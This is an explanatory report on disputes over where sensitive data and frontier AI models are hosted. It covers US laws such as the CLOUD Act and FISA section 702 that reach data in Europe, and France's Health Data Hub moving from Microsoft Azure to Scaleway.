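# Sovereign cloud disputes and state control over where frontier AI models run

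## Clouds, AI models and what a government may want to control

A sovereign cloud dispute is a disagreement over whether sensitive data, usually a government's or its citizens', may be stored on computers that a foreign company runs. For example, a ministry or hospital rents storage and software from a provider headquartered in another country, and a regulator, court or competitor objects that the other country's government now has some power over the data. Europe has argued about this for years. The best-known case concerns France's Health Data Hub, a national platform for research on patient data. Microsoft hosted it from 2019, and the French provider Scaleway won the contract to host it in April 2026. In June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law on the subject, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the European Parliament and the member states have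 yet to adopt.

This report covers AI models as well as clouds because the most capable general-purpose models, which the industry calls frontier models, run in the same kind of data centre that stores hospital records. Whoever has power over the data centre, or over the company that runs it, may also have power over the model. How much power, and which government has it, depends on details of how clouds and models work.

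### The layers of a cloud service

Cloud computing gives a customer processing, storage or software over a network on demand, while somebody else owns and maintains the machines. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing on the draft law, adopts the EU cybersecurity agency's classification of these services. With an infrastructure service, the customer gets a virtual computer and installs the operating system itself. With a platform service, it gets tools for building and running its own programs. With an application service, it gets finished software, such as an office suite or a videoconferencing service. The more ready-made the service, the more of the work the provider does and the more access it has to the data the customer stores.

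All of these rest on a stack of hardware and software. The lowest layer is a building with power and cooling, which houses the servers. The servers contain chips, which for AI are mostly graphics processors. Virtualisation software divides each physical machine into several virtual ones so that unrelated customers can share it. Management software creates accounts, checks who may log in, installs updates and keeps records. Applications run on top. A worried government should probably look hardest at the management software, because its administrators can usually copy or switch off whatever runs above it, unless the customer has taken special precautions.

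Each layer can have an owner from a different country. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys what companies sell as "sovereign" and finds many such mixtures. S3NS, a French cloud company owned mostly by the French group Thales, runs on Google's technology. Bleu, a joint venture of the French firms Orange and Capgemini, runs on Microsoft's. Amazon owns its European Sovereign Cloud outright, through German subsidiaries, and lets only staff who live in the EU operate it. Whether the French ventures or Amazon's cloud is more European depends on which risks one is worried about.

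The chips in such data centres usually come from Nvidia, an American company. Kazakhstan planned to house its first supercomputer within its borders, but American export controls on Nvidia chips still delayed the purchase, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, considers three things: how much AI computing capacity is on a country's territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. A country can do well on one of these and badly on another. A longer list from Brookings (2026), an American research institute, runs from minerals and energy through networks and data to models, and at each step a few suppliers can hold up everyone else.

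### Training, inference and weights

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in many layers. The strengths of the connections between units are numbers called weights. During training, a computer feeds the network an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than a hundred experts wrote for governments, the first stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

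Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of these files and enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it again, so both thieves and governments care where the copies are.

Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. A single answer needs far less computing than training, though the gap has narrowed because newer "reasoning" systems work through many intermediate steps before they reply. For a customer, the main difference is that training was done once, before they started using the model, while inference happens every time somebody types a question. The question, along with any patient notes or draft contracts in it, has to be sent to wherever the weights are.

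Laws written specifically for AI have mostly focused on training rather than inference. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, regulators presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> elementary calculations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares this threshold with its British counterpart and an American one that has since been revoked, and finds that none of them attaches any obligation to inference. Disputes over hosted data are therefore more relevant to inference than most AI law is.

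### How a customer reaches a frontier model

The simplest way to use a model is through the developer's own website or application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send requests to the developer's computers. The customer sends text and receives text, but never has access to the weights.

A customer can also use a model through a large cloud provider's platform, but who handles the data depends on the platform, so a hospital's lawyer, for example, would have to check each one. Several clouds sell Claude, the model family of the American developer Anthropic, under different arrangements. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon handles the customer's data inside its own systems. Since May 2026, Amazon has also offered the Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon Web Services). Customers log in and pay through Amazon, but Anthropic operates the service and the data goes outside Amazon's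 security boundary (AWS, 2026). At launch, this version offered a choice between global and United States inference. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* recommends Bedrock for customers with strict rules about region. On Microsoft's cloud, Claude can run on Microsoft's machines while Anthropic operates the inference and is responsible for the data, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. On Google's platform, Google is the operator.

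Customers keep fairly little control on any of these hosted routes. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) examines, layer by layer, what organisations control when they use models they do not own. They usually keep control of their own data but have no access to the weights. Their requests often go to a cloud region that a foreign company operates, sometimes with a contractual promise that the data will stay there.

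The remaining option is to run a copy on the customer's own machines. For most customers this means an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. These models can be very large. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights), and its weights became public on 26 July 2026, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). A developer can open a closed model later but cannot take an open release back, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat as one of the defining features of open weights in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. NTIA, the telecommunications agency in the US Department of Commerce, also observes that such releases cannot be undone. A developer can delete the files from a download site, but people who already have them can keep sharing them.

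The drawbacks of this independence are that the largest open models take a great deal of hardware and skill to run and are somewhat behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an ongoing collection of measurements by an American research group, put the average lag at four months in May 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October.

A few closed models can also run in customers' own data centres. Google installs its Gemini models there on hardware it supplies, while keeping ownership of the models. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions, one connected to the outside and one with no outside connection.

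### Compelled access, cut-off and hosting rules

People who complain about losing "sovereignty" in the cloud may mean quite different powers, and much of the confusion in these debates comes from treating those powers as the same.

Compelled access is a government's power to make a company hand over data the company holds or controls. For example, a prosecutor investigating a fraud might order a cloud provider to produce a suspect's stored email. When the provider complies, the suspect's service keeps working, and the suspect may not find out for a long time, if ever.

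A cut-off occurs when a provider stops or degrades a service abroad because a government's order or law requires it. In June 2026, an order from the United States government made Anthropic cut off foreign users of some of its models. Users lose the service in a cut-off, but nobody reads their files.

A hosting rule sets where data or a service must be located, or who may run it. CADA would introduce such rules. The Commission wants Europe's most sensitive public data to stay in Europe. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that member states would have to assess their critical services against four levels of sensitivity before buying cloud computing for them.

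Compelled access and cut-off work through the provider. A hosting rule works mostly on the customer, and governments tend to adopt one because they fear that another government will use access or cut-off. A precaution against one power does not necessarily protect against another. A ministry that keeps a second copy of its records with another provider will survive a cut-off much better, but the copy does not protect against compelled access and, if anything, gives a prosecutor one more company to send an order to.

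### Power over a place and power over a company

If a hospital in Lyon keeps its patient records in a Paris data centre run by a company whose parent is in the United States, whose law applies to the records?

French law applies to a data centre in Paris because the building stands in France. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. French police can enter the data centre with a warrant, and the French data protection authority can fine the operator. American law may also apply if the operator's parent company is American, because under the nationality principle a state may regulate its own nationals, including companies, even for what they do abroad. An American judge cannot send officers into a building in Paris, but can order the parent company to fetch a file from there and punish it in the United States if it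 refuses.

Suppose the operator moves the records to Virginia. The United States then has authority through both the records' location and the operator's American ownership, while France keeps only its authority over the hospital, which it can still forbid to send records abroad. Suppose instead that the records stay in Paris and a French group buys the operator. The United States loses its claim through ownership, but if the new owner keeps renting its management software from an American firm, that firm must still obey American orders, including an order to stop supplying updates.

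A claim of jurisdiction also does not guarantee control. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), the source for the account of the two principles, stresses that several governments can claim jurisdiction over the same data centre at once. Which one prevails depends on its power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and international agreements. In the Lyon case, the parent company might comply, go to court, or find that French law prohibits what American law demands.

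Cases like the hospital's are common. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 percent of them by investment value. A rule that only requires data to stay in the country would not change the American parent company's position. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) similarly concludes that the location of the machines may not matter much for customers, because one country's legal orders may apply to infrastructure in another.

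### A definition, and an open question

*Open but Not Powerless* (2025), from the European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, defines EU digital sovereignty as the Union's capacity "to exercise strategic independence in the digital domain" while staying open and connected to global networks. This describes a capacity of the whole Union and sets no test for a single contract, so a hospital's purchasing office cannot use it to choose between a French company that runs on Google's software and an American company with German subsidiaries. Independence and openness also conflict in such cases, and the definition does not specify how much of one to give up for the other.

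Other official definitions have a different emphasis. In a 2025 joint declaration, the member states referred to their ability to act autonomously and choose their own solutions. The *Franco-German Joint paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) starts from a much more demanding requirement, the capability to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies. The Joint Research Centre's brief acknowledges that there is still no clear, shared definition.

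In practice, officials and judges have worked out what sovereignty requires case by case, and nearly all of their cases have been about data. The hospital in Lyon might also use an American frontier model, running in the same building in Paris, to summarise its patients' notes. Do disputes about hosted data predict how states will treat hosted frontier models?

There are good reasons to expect disputes over AI models to resemble those over sovereign clouds. The providers are often the same companies, the same two grounds of jurisdiction apply, and the EU is putting both subjects into one law. The main reason for doubt is that the data and the models have different owners. A French hospital owns its records, and France worries that a foreign government might read them. The American developer owns the model's weights, and the government with most reason to worry about where they end up may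 be the American one. If relations go bad, the hospital can move a copy of its records to a French provider, but it cannot take the model.

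## How United States law reaches data held in Europe

A French Senate report on hosting public data names three American legal texts that could expose the records the Lyon hospital keeps in Paris with an American-owned provider: the CLOUD Act, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and Executive Order 12333. Under the executive order, intelligence agencies collect information abroad by their own means, for instance from undersea cables, but they cannot use it to make a company hand anything over. To compel the provider, a criminal investigator would rely on the CLOUD Act and an intelligence agency on section 702 of FISA. The hospital would have very different protections in each case.

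### The CLOUD Act: a warrant for data in another country

The CLOUD Act grew out of a drug investigation in which American prosecutors obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in July 2016 a federal appeals court sided with the company. It held that the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law under which investigators demand data from providers, did not cover data stored abroad. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), no court had ruled this way before and many other courts disagreed. Some providers then refused warrants for foreign-stored data even when both the suspect and the crime were American. The government appealed to the Supreme Court, but Congress changed the law by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the justices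 ruled. The Court declared the case moot on 17 April, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* recounts.

The one-sentence change to the 1986 law requires a provider to hand over communications and customer records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. The law's reach therefore depends on whether the company has the data or can get it. Congress did not define that phrase, as the American law professor Peter Swire and two co-authors point out in *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019). The same phrase determines which documents a party must produce in American civil lawsuits, where courts disagree about its meaning. Some courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain a document, and others ask whether it could obtain it in practice.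 Under the practical test, a parent company would probably have to hand over a European subsidiary's files if the parent's engineers can log into the subsidiary's systems.

Investigators need a warrant from a judge to obtain the content of an account. They must swear a statement showing probable cause that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it, and the warrant must describe what they are looking for. The Justice Department says a warrant cannot authorise bulk collection. The legal standard is lower for information about a customer, such as a name or payment details, and investigators can get some of it with a subpoena that no judge has reviewed. A judge can forbid the provider to tell the customer about the demand.

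The provider can argue that the warrant is too broad, that it does not control the data, or that the American court has no jurisdiction over it. It can also argue that obeying would break foreign law, which is a real difficulty in Europe. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's order can be recognized or enforced only if it rests on an international agreement, although the regulation's other grounds for transferring data may still apply. The Justice Department replies that prosecutors can narrow the request, negotiate, or use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which a French court would obtain the data for them. The treaty process can take many months. If prosecutors insist on the American warrant, the Department expects the judge to weigh both countries' interests, and the provider may lose even if French law forbids the disclosure.

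The CLOUD Act also lets the United States sign executive agreements with other countries. Each side removes the legal barriers that stop its providers from answering the other's orders, so British police, for example, can send an order directly to an American company. The orders must concern serious crime, identify a specific person or account, and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. Foreign orders may not target Americans, and the partner country can ask for similar protection. An agreement does not require a provider to comply, nor does it give either government jurisdiction over a company it could not already reach.

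Britain and Australia have such agreements. Negotiations with the EU began in 2019 and were still unfinished in 2025. An agreement might not make French data safer. Providers can currently argue that European law forbids disclosure, and an agreement would remove that conflict for the orders it covers. But the Act also gives providers a special right to contest a warrant about a foreigner living abroad, which they can use only if disclosure would break the law of a country that has an agreement.

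### Section 702: surveillance without individual warrants

Intelligence agencies have to show a court much less than criminal investigators do. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit certifications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret. As the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains, the certifications set out the categories of foreign intelligence the agencies may collect and the procedures for choosing targets. If the court approves, collection can continue for up to a year, and the agencies select the individual targets themselves.

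A target must be a non-American whom the agency reasonably believes to be outside the United States. The agency must expect to obtain foreign intelligence, which includes information relevant to American foreign policy, but it doesn't need to suspect the person of a crime or of working for a foreign government. A French official working on trade or defence could qualify, but most patients of the Lyon hospital would be of no interest.

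Under Section 702, once the government has chosen a target, it can direct "electronic communication service providers" to help. This category includes cloud companies, and Congress widened it in 2024. Unlike the CLOUD Act, Section 702 does not explicitly address data held abroad, but the American law professor Stephen Vladeck advised Germany's data protection authorities in 2021 that it covers data held in Europe by a provider under American jurisdiction.

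The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates that there were 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the privacy site anoni.net. The count is worldwide and does not show how many targets were in Europe, or how much of the collected material came from business and government cloud accounts rather than personal email.

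Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Congress had set it to expire on 20 April and extended it twice for short periods while members argued over whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' messages. Collection continues because orders and directives already issued stay in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Lawmakers have indicated that the surveillance court approved a new one-year certification in March. A provider that refuses a directive can still argue its case before the court, which can hold it in contempt if it loses and does not comply. The Brennan Center, an American legal advocacy group, calculates that collection can run until 17 March 2027.

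If Congress does nothing by then, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This would protect most ordinary Europeans much better. It would protect government data less, because a French ministry is part of a foreign power under the law.

Renewal looks quite possible. Sledge (2026) reported on 20 November in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing for it before the newly elected Congress sits. Two days earlier, negotiators had not decided whether to include renewal in the annual defence bill. The warrant requirement that reformers want would cover only searches for Americans' communications, so it would not help Europeans.

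### Schrems II and the Data Privacy Framework

The EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. In 2016 the Commission accepted Privacy Shield, which let American companies receive data from Europe if they promised to follow certain privacy principles. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained about Facebook's transfers from Ireland to the United States. On 16 July 2020, in the case known as Schrems II, the EU Court of Justice struck Privacy Shield down.

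The judges found that section 702 and Executive Order 12333 did not limit surveillance of non-Americans to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no rights they could enforce against the American authorities in court. The United States had created an ombudsperson for complaints, but this official belonged to the State Department and could not give binding orders to the intelligence agencies. The court still allowed companies to transfer data under standard contract clauses approved by the Commission, as long as they checked whether the receiving country's law would undermine the protections in those clauses.

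President Biden responded with an executive order in October 2022. It limits signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate for a list of objectives. It also lets Europeans complain, first to a civil liberties officer in the intelligence administration and then to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose members come from outside the government. The Commission accepted these changes and adopted the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. Congress did not write the safeguards into section 702, so they rest mainly on a presidential order, which a later president can withdraw.

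Philippe Latombe, a member of the French National Assembly, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued, among other things, that the Review Court was not independent because it sits within the executive branch, and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It found that the rules against removing the Review Court's members sufficiently protected its independence, and it accepted judicial review after collection. The court assessed American law as it stood in 2023, so it did not consider President Trump's dismissal in January 2025 of Democratic members of the board that oversees privacy in American intelligence work.

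Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. The appeal does not suspend the framework, and the Commission's CADA proposal of June 2026 still treats it as part of existing EU law.

If Latombe ultimately wins, transfers to the United States would become legally risky again, as they were after 2020, but the Lyon hospital's basic problem would remain. The framework covers data sent to the United States, and the hospital's data may stay in Paris until an American order arrives. The Commission concedes in the CADA proposal that the framework does not remove concerns about dependence on foreign providers.

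### What Microsoft told the French Senate

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement heard Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). The senators asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data hosted by Microsoft would never go to foreign authorities without French agreement. He replied, "No, I can't guarantee that", according to the English version of the Senate's report reproduced in Pixel Envy's *French Data Under U.S. Firms Is Not Protected From U.S. Government Access*. He also said that Microsoft had promised in its contracts to resist requests from foreign authorities and that no European company had been affected so far, PPC Land reported.

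Carniaux was describing what an American court could force Microsoft to do. His answer is not evidence that the company had handed over French data.

### What the providers' figures show

Microsoft, Amazon and Google answered similar questions under oath on 13 May 2026, before a National Assembly inquiry that Latombe chaired. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), the president of Microsoft France, Corine de Bilbao, said that it had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities. She reported one case in three years for private companies. This seems inconsistent with Carniaux's statement, unless the case came later or the two were counting differently. Amazon's representative said that no request had led it to give the American government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States. Google gave only a range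 for FISA requests, from 0 to 500, because American law does not allow a more exact figure.

If these answers are accurate, disclosures of European business and government data are rare. The answers are much weaker evidence about section 702. Latombe doubted that a company could publish an exact count when some requests are secret, although Amazon's representative insisted that its figure included them. A count of past disclosures also cannot show what a company would do with the next order. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, repeatedly asked whether the companies would have to hand over data once they had lost in court. Only Google's representative said plainly that his company complies with judges' orders.

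### Foreign ownership and the reach of "control"

European governments can also compel providers to hand over data stored abroad. The EU's e-evidence regulation, adopted in 2023, lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever the data is stored. The Justice Department lists France, Ireland and Spain among the countries that claim power over data abroad, and Google told the deputies that it receives about 15,000 requests a year in France. So the CLOUD Act is less unusual than it sometimes appears in European debate. The e-evidence rules are less comparable to section 702 because they concern criminal cases.

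A European-owned provider can also be subject to United States law. Inside Privacy (2019), a law-firm blog, explains that if a French cloud company opens a subsidiary in New York, investigators can serve an order on the subsidiary. The order can cover data held by the French parent if the subsidiary has possession, custody or control of it. A sales office that cannot log into the Paris systems has a good argument that it lacks all three, but the argument is much weaker for an office whose engineers maintain those systems. Even without a subsidiary, a foreign company may do enough business in the United States for a court to claim jurisdiction over it, which the Justice Department says depends on the facts.

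American ownership still matters because an American parent is plainly within the courts' jurisdiction and can usually instruct its subsidiaries, so prosecutors have far less to prove. For the Lyon hospital, a French provider with no American business would carry the least risk of compelled access. The risk with a French provider that has American operations would fall between the two, depending on who in the company can open the files.

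## France's Health Data Hub, from Microsoft to Scaleway

The French parliament created the Health Data Hub in July 2019 so that researchers could use medical data that public bodies had already collected. Its official name is the Plateforme des données de santé, and the English name is now used mainly in dealings abroad. Laurent Vilbœuf, its interim director until April 2026, testified under oath to the inquiry chaired by Philippe Latombe that the hub grew out of a report on AI and health data by two members of parliament. They had described researchers' difficulty getting access to the data (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 6*, 2026).

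The Health Data Hub, which calls itself a national one-stop shop, helps research teams with the legal steps and then gives them a secure workspace on its computers, where they can analyse data but take out only anonymised results. By the end of 2025 it had supported more than 230 projects, 73 of them new that year, and 169 planned to use its technical platform, according to the Plateforme des données de santé's *Bilan annuel 2025* (2026). Some of the work involves medical scans, and the hub has built tools that mask identifying details in the image files. Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, observed that companies training AI models want large, clean collections like this one.

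The dispute concerns data from the SNDS, France's national health data system. Its main database contains the public health insurer's reimbursement records. Nearly everyone in France has public health insurance, so the records cover tens of millions of people. Codes replace names and social security numbers, but a long enough list of treatments and dates may still identify someone, and French rules treat the records as personal data.

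The insurer manages this database. When a project needs data from it, the hub's staff write extraction code and send it to the insurer to run. Hela Ghariani, who became the hub's director in April 2026, wants a permanent copy so that her staff can extract the data themselves. She explained in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2026) that the copy would not remove any approvals. A scientific and ethics committee would still check that each project served the public interest, and the CNIL, France's data protection authority, would still check that it complied with the GDPR. Researchers would wait less once they had those approvals.

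Critics of the hosting arrangement worried most about the permanent copy of the SNDS because it puts almost everybody's records on the host's machines, whereas a study of heart failure puts one group of patients' records there for a few years.

### The choice of Microsoft in 2019

The health ministry's statistics department began the hub's technical platform on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in 2019. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that officials held no competitive tender. The hub later took over the arrangement and signed a contract with Microsoft's Irish subsidiary on 15 April 2020, a month into the first Covid lockdown.

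Officials defended the choice of Microsoft on technical grounds. The platform had to give many teams separate, scalable workspaces, each protected by several layers of security. Vilbœuf said market studies since 2019 had repeatedly found French providers unable to supply all the functions or meet the security rules for health data. Officials also maintained that the hub could leave Microsoft. In its announcement of the move to Scaleway, the Plateforme des données de santé (2026) dates its first study of how to change hosts to November 2019.

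It is harder to establish how open the choice of Microsoft was. Consultants, mainly from Capgemini, worked inside the hub's teams and cost about €10 million, nearly as much as the €10.5 million that Azure cost up to February 2026. Latombe asked whether Capgemini had taken part in choosing Microsoft, and Vilbœuf replied that he could not see what had happened before 2020.

### What the judge accepted in October 2020

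The hub's first big job came in April 2020, when the health minister let it collect a wide range of data about the Covid epidemic, including hospital records and test results. Free-software associations and other critics took the matter to the urgent-cases judge at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In June the judge rejected most of their first application but demanded further guarantees about how the hub anonymised the data, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Health Data Hub* reported.

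Schrems II followed in July, and the critics applied again on 28 September, now joined by doctors' unions, journalists and a haemophilia association. They asked the judge to stop the hub from centralising Covid data on Microsoft's servers. The CNIL supported a suspension, according to *French Court refuses to suspend Microsoft's hosting*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

In the Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 13 octobre 2020* (2020), the judge refused to suspend Microsoft's hosting of the Health Data Hub. The judge considered separately the data that Microsoft might send to the United States under its contract and the data that American agencies might demand from the company.

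The judge saw no serious problem with data transfers under the contract. The data were in the Netherlands and due to move to France. Microsoft had agreed in September not to process them outside the specified area without the hub's approval, and the minister had banned transfers outside the EU four days before the ruling.

The judge took the risk of American demands much more seriously. Microsoft encrypted the data, but neither the encryption nor the precautions around the keys ruled out access by the company. It "cannot be totally excluded", in the judge's words, that Microsoft would have to satisfy a request under section 702, and doing so would break the GDPR. The judge nevertheless left the hosting in place, for reasons that went beyond the emergency:

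- The EU court had not decided in Schrems II whether an American company's subsidiary could process data inside Europe.
- The critics had shown a risk of a violation, not an actual one, and the data carried codes in place of names.
- Researchers needed the platform to study Covid, and the hub had no technical equivalent at the time.

The judge ordered the hub to sign a contract amendment within fifteen days. The amendment had to state that Microsoft's promise to disclose data only when required by law referred to European or member-state law, and that it covered every service that might handle health data. The hub also had to keep asking Microsoft for better technical protection. The CNIL had to check for each project that using the platform was proportionate to the health risk and that no satisfactory alternative was available in time.

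The amendment was probably the weakest of these safeguards. It would give the hub a good claim against Microsoft for breach of contract, but it could not release the American parent company from an American order. The case-by-case check was stronger because it allowed the use of Azure only when there was no alternative. The ruling was provisional. A judge in this procedure can order only quick measures against grave and manifestly illegal harm, and according to the ruling, the government itself intended to remove the risk, perhaps by choosing another provider.

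### The promise to leave, and the EMC2 authorisation

Olivier Véran, then health minister, promised in 2020 to move the hub away from Microsoft, according to a 2021 hearing at the Assemblée nationale. Latombe put the deadline at eighteen months, or around mid-2022, but the government missed it by years.

The CNIL had no direct control over the hub's choice of host, but the hub needed its approval to hold the data. According to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS, the CNIL declined to approve a permanent transfer of the full SNDS, citing the reach of American law. The hub therefore could not put its most useful database on the host that had the functions it wanted.

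The CNIL was more flexible about smaller collections. On 21 December 2023 it authorised EMC2, a data warehouse on Azure that would combine records from a few hospitals with the matching SNDS data, partly for studies that the European Medicines Agency wanted. At the CNIL's request, the hub, the state's digital directorate (Dinum) and the health ministry's digital office had studied the market and concluded that no provider beyond the reach of non-European law could meet the project's needs in time. The CNIL accepted the finding, said it regretted the situation, and limited the authorisation to three years.

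Latombe has questioned that study. He told Vilbœuf that it had named Amazon and Microsoft as the only possible providers, and that French companies had apparently not been asked the same questions as American ones. He wondered whether its purpose was to justify Azure. Latombe is not a neutral critic, since he also sued to annul the EU-US data framework, but Vilbœuf could not say how the study was done and promised him an answer later.

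French cloud companies and associations challenged the EMC2 authorisation in the Conseil d'État. The court refused to suspend it in March 2024 and dismissed the main challenge that November. Vilbœuf read the court's decisions as finding the risk very low, given the security measures, but not zero. *Les enjeux de souveraineté des systèmes d'information civils de l'État* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, includes a chronology of the litigation as an annex. By early February 2026 the court had heard a further challenge but had not yet ruled, so ministers had to decide about moving the hub without knowing whether the existing arrangement was lawful.

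### Article 31 of the SREN law

Parliament lost patience before the government did, although the state already had a policy for its own cloud purchases. The May 2023 version told ministries to put particularly sensitive data on services with SecNumCloud, a qualification from the French cybersecurity agency that includes protection against non-European law. According to a later hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the policy applies only if the data are covered by a legally protected secret and a breach would also be likely to harm public order, public safety, health, life or intellectual property.

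Article 31 of the law of 21 May 2024 on securing and regulating the digital space (the SREN law) turned much of this policy into a legal duty. State bodies that put such data on a commercial cloud must choose a service that protects the data from foreign authorities unless European or member-state law permits their access. The duty covers the hub. A project already under way can ask for an exemption, which must end within eighteen months of an acceptable service becoming available in France.

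The Health Data Hub had always defended its use of Azure by pointing to the lack of an alternative. The exemption in Article 31 still allows that defence, but once someone finds an alternative, the hub has a deadline to switch.

The government had six months to issue a decree setting the criteria for an acceptable service and the terms of the exemption. *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026), a teaching case about the decision on the hub, notes that the decree was more than a year overdue in early February 2026. It still had not been issued on 17 March, when Latombe asked Vilbœuf how the hub was coping without it. Vilbœuf answered that everybody had the law in mind when he arrived, and that moving to a sovereign provider would put the hub in a good position to comply. So the law influenced the choice even though officials had no approved criteria to apply.

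### From an interim plan to a direct move

The government's first plan for leaving Microsoft covered only part of the move. It came out of a December 2023 report by a mission under Jérôme Marchand-Arvier, *Fédérer les acteurs de l'écosystème pour libérer l'utilisation secondaire des données*. The hub would keep a replica of the insurer's database on separate Oracle technology, outside Azure, while it looked for a permanent host. The researchers' workspaces would have been left for later. Oracle is also an American company, though the plan used its database software rather than Microsoft's hosting.

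The hub had started buying this interim system when Dinum asked whether it had recently reviewed the cloud market. The hub estimated that the interim system would not have been ready until May 2027. By early February 2026, an expert mission had concluded that the hub could move directly to a permanent host, and Vilbœuf said this would take about as long and cost less. The hub dropped the interim plan.

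On 9 February the hub published its requirements through a catalogue of cloud services run by UGAP, the state's central purchasing body. This was faster than a negotiated tender, but Latombe cited a Senate estimate that fees for using the catalogue came to around 30 percent. Providers had a month to reply, and the hub questioned them at the end of March. On 23 April it announced that it had chosen Scaleway, a subsidiary of the French telecoms group iliad.

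Eight providers had made offers against more than 350 technical requirements, and Ghariani told the inquiry that none met them all. She had worked on the 2023 study before joining the hub, and said that the tools for controlling who can log in and do what had improved since then, as had the handling of encryption keys and Kubernetes, the software that starts, stops and scales the many small programs a platform consists of. Experts from Dinum, the health ministry and the research institute Inria helped with the comparison and agreed with the hub that it could work around the missing functions safely and in reasonable time. Scaleway's offer was among the cheapest, although Ghariani would not promise long-term savings.

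When Scaleway won, it did not have the SecNumCloud qualification that the state's own policy prescribes. It held HDS, the certificate that every host of health data in France must have, and Scaleway (2026) spoke of the "credibility of its roadmap" towards SecNumCloud, which it called essential for hosting the hub's sensitive data. The choice is defensible, since Scaleway's French ownership already removes the most direct route for an American order and the hub could not load the SNDS immediately anyway. But a delay in the qualification could hold up the hub, or force officials to decide whether French ownership is enough without it.

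The hub expects to run its own copy of the SNDS between late 2026 and early 2027, a timetable it repeated to its general assembly on 7 May. *Fonctionnalités de la plateforme technologique* (Plateforme des données de santé, 2026), a feature list from the same month, puts the migration among the items still in analysis or development. Before any data move, the new platform needs a security audit, including a penetration test, and the CNIL must authorise the copy. Two Scaleway engineers are to work within the hub's team while the platform is being built.

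The hub plans to keep Azure running for twelve to eighteen months, because more than 250 projects are on it and Ghariani does not want to interrupt them. During that time it will pay for two platforms, and the projects still on Azure will have the same legal exposure as before.

### Researchers' delays and legal exposure

The case for Azure was that it worked and that research could not wait. This was a serious argument in 2020, when researchers had an epidemic to study. Criminals are probably more likely to steal an ordinary patient's medical records than an American intelligence agency is to order their disclosure. If French providers really had poorer controls over logins and encryption keys, moving the data to them early might have made it less safe.

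The argument looks worse in hindsight because Azure did not deliver the speed. Vilbœuf conceded that waiting times for data were still excessive and that the choice of Microsoft had quickly handicapped the hub. Microsoft's role worried hospitals and research institutes whose data the hub needed, and he spent part of his short term repairing those relations. According to Chatelain, the Cour des comptes had calculated that the project, which was supposed to return €54 million, had returned about €500,000. Vilbœuf disputed the figures and thought it very hard to put a price on medical research. He also blamed factors unrelated to Microsoft, including the demanding approval rules and the pandemic. Still, the hub spent years without the copy that would have shortened waiting times, and the CNIL objected to that copy because of the host.

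Nobody has shown that an American authority ever obtained data from the hub, and Microsoft denied any such disclosure in its May 2026 testimony. The critics were worried about a possible future disclosure, which could not be undone. Security measures reduce that risk, for example by letting the hub refuse Microsoft's engineers access to the data. But Vilbœuf could not tell the inquiry whether the data stay encrypted while researchers' programs process them, which is when a host could most easily read them.

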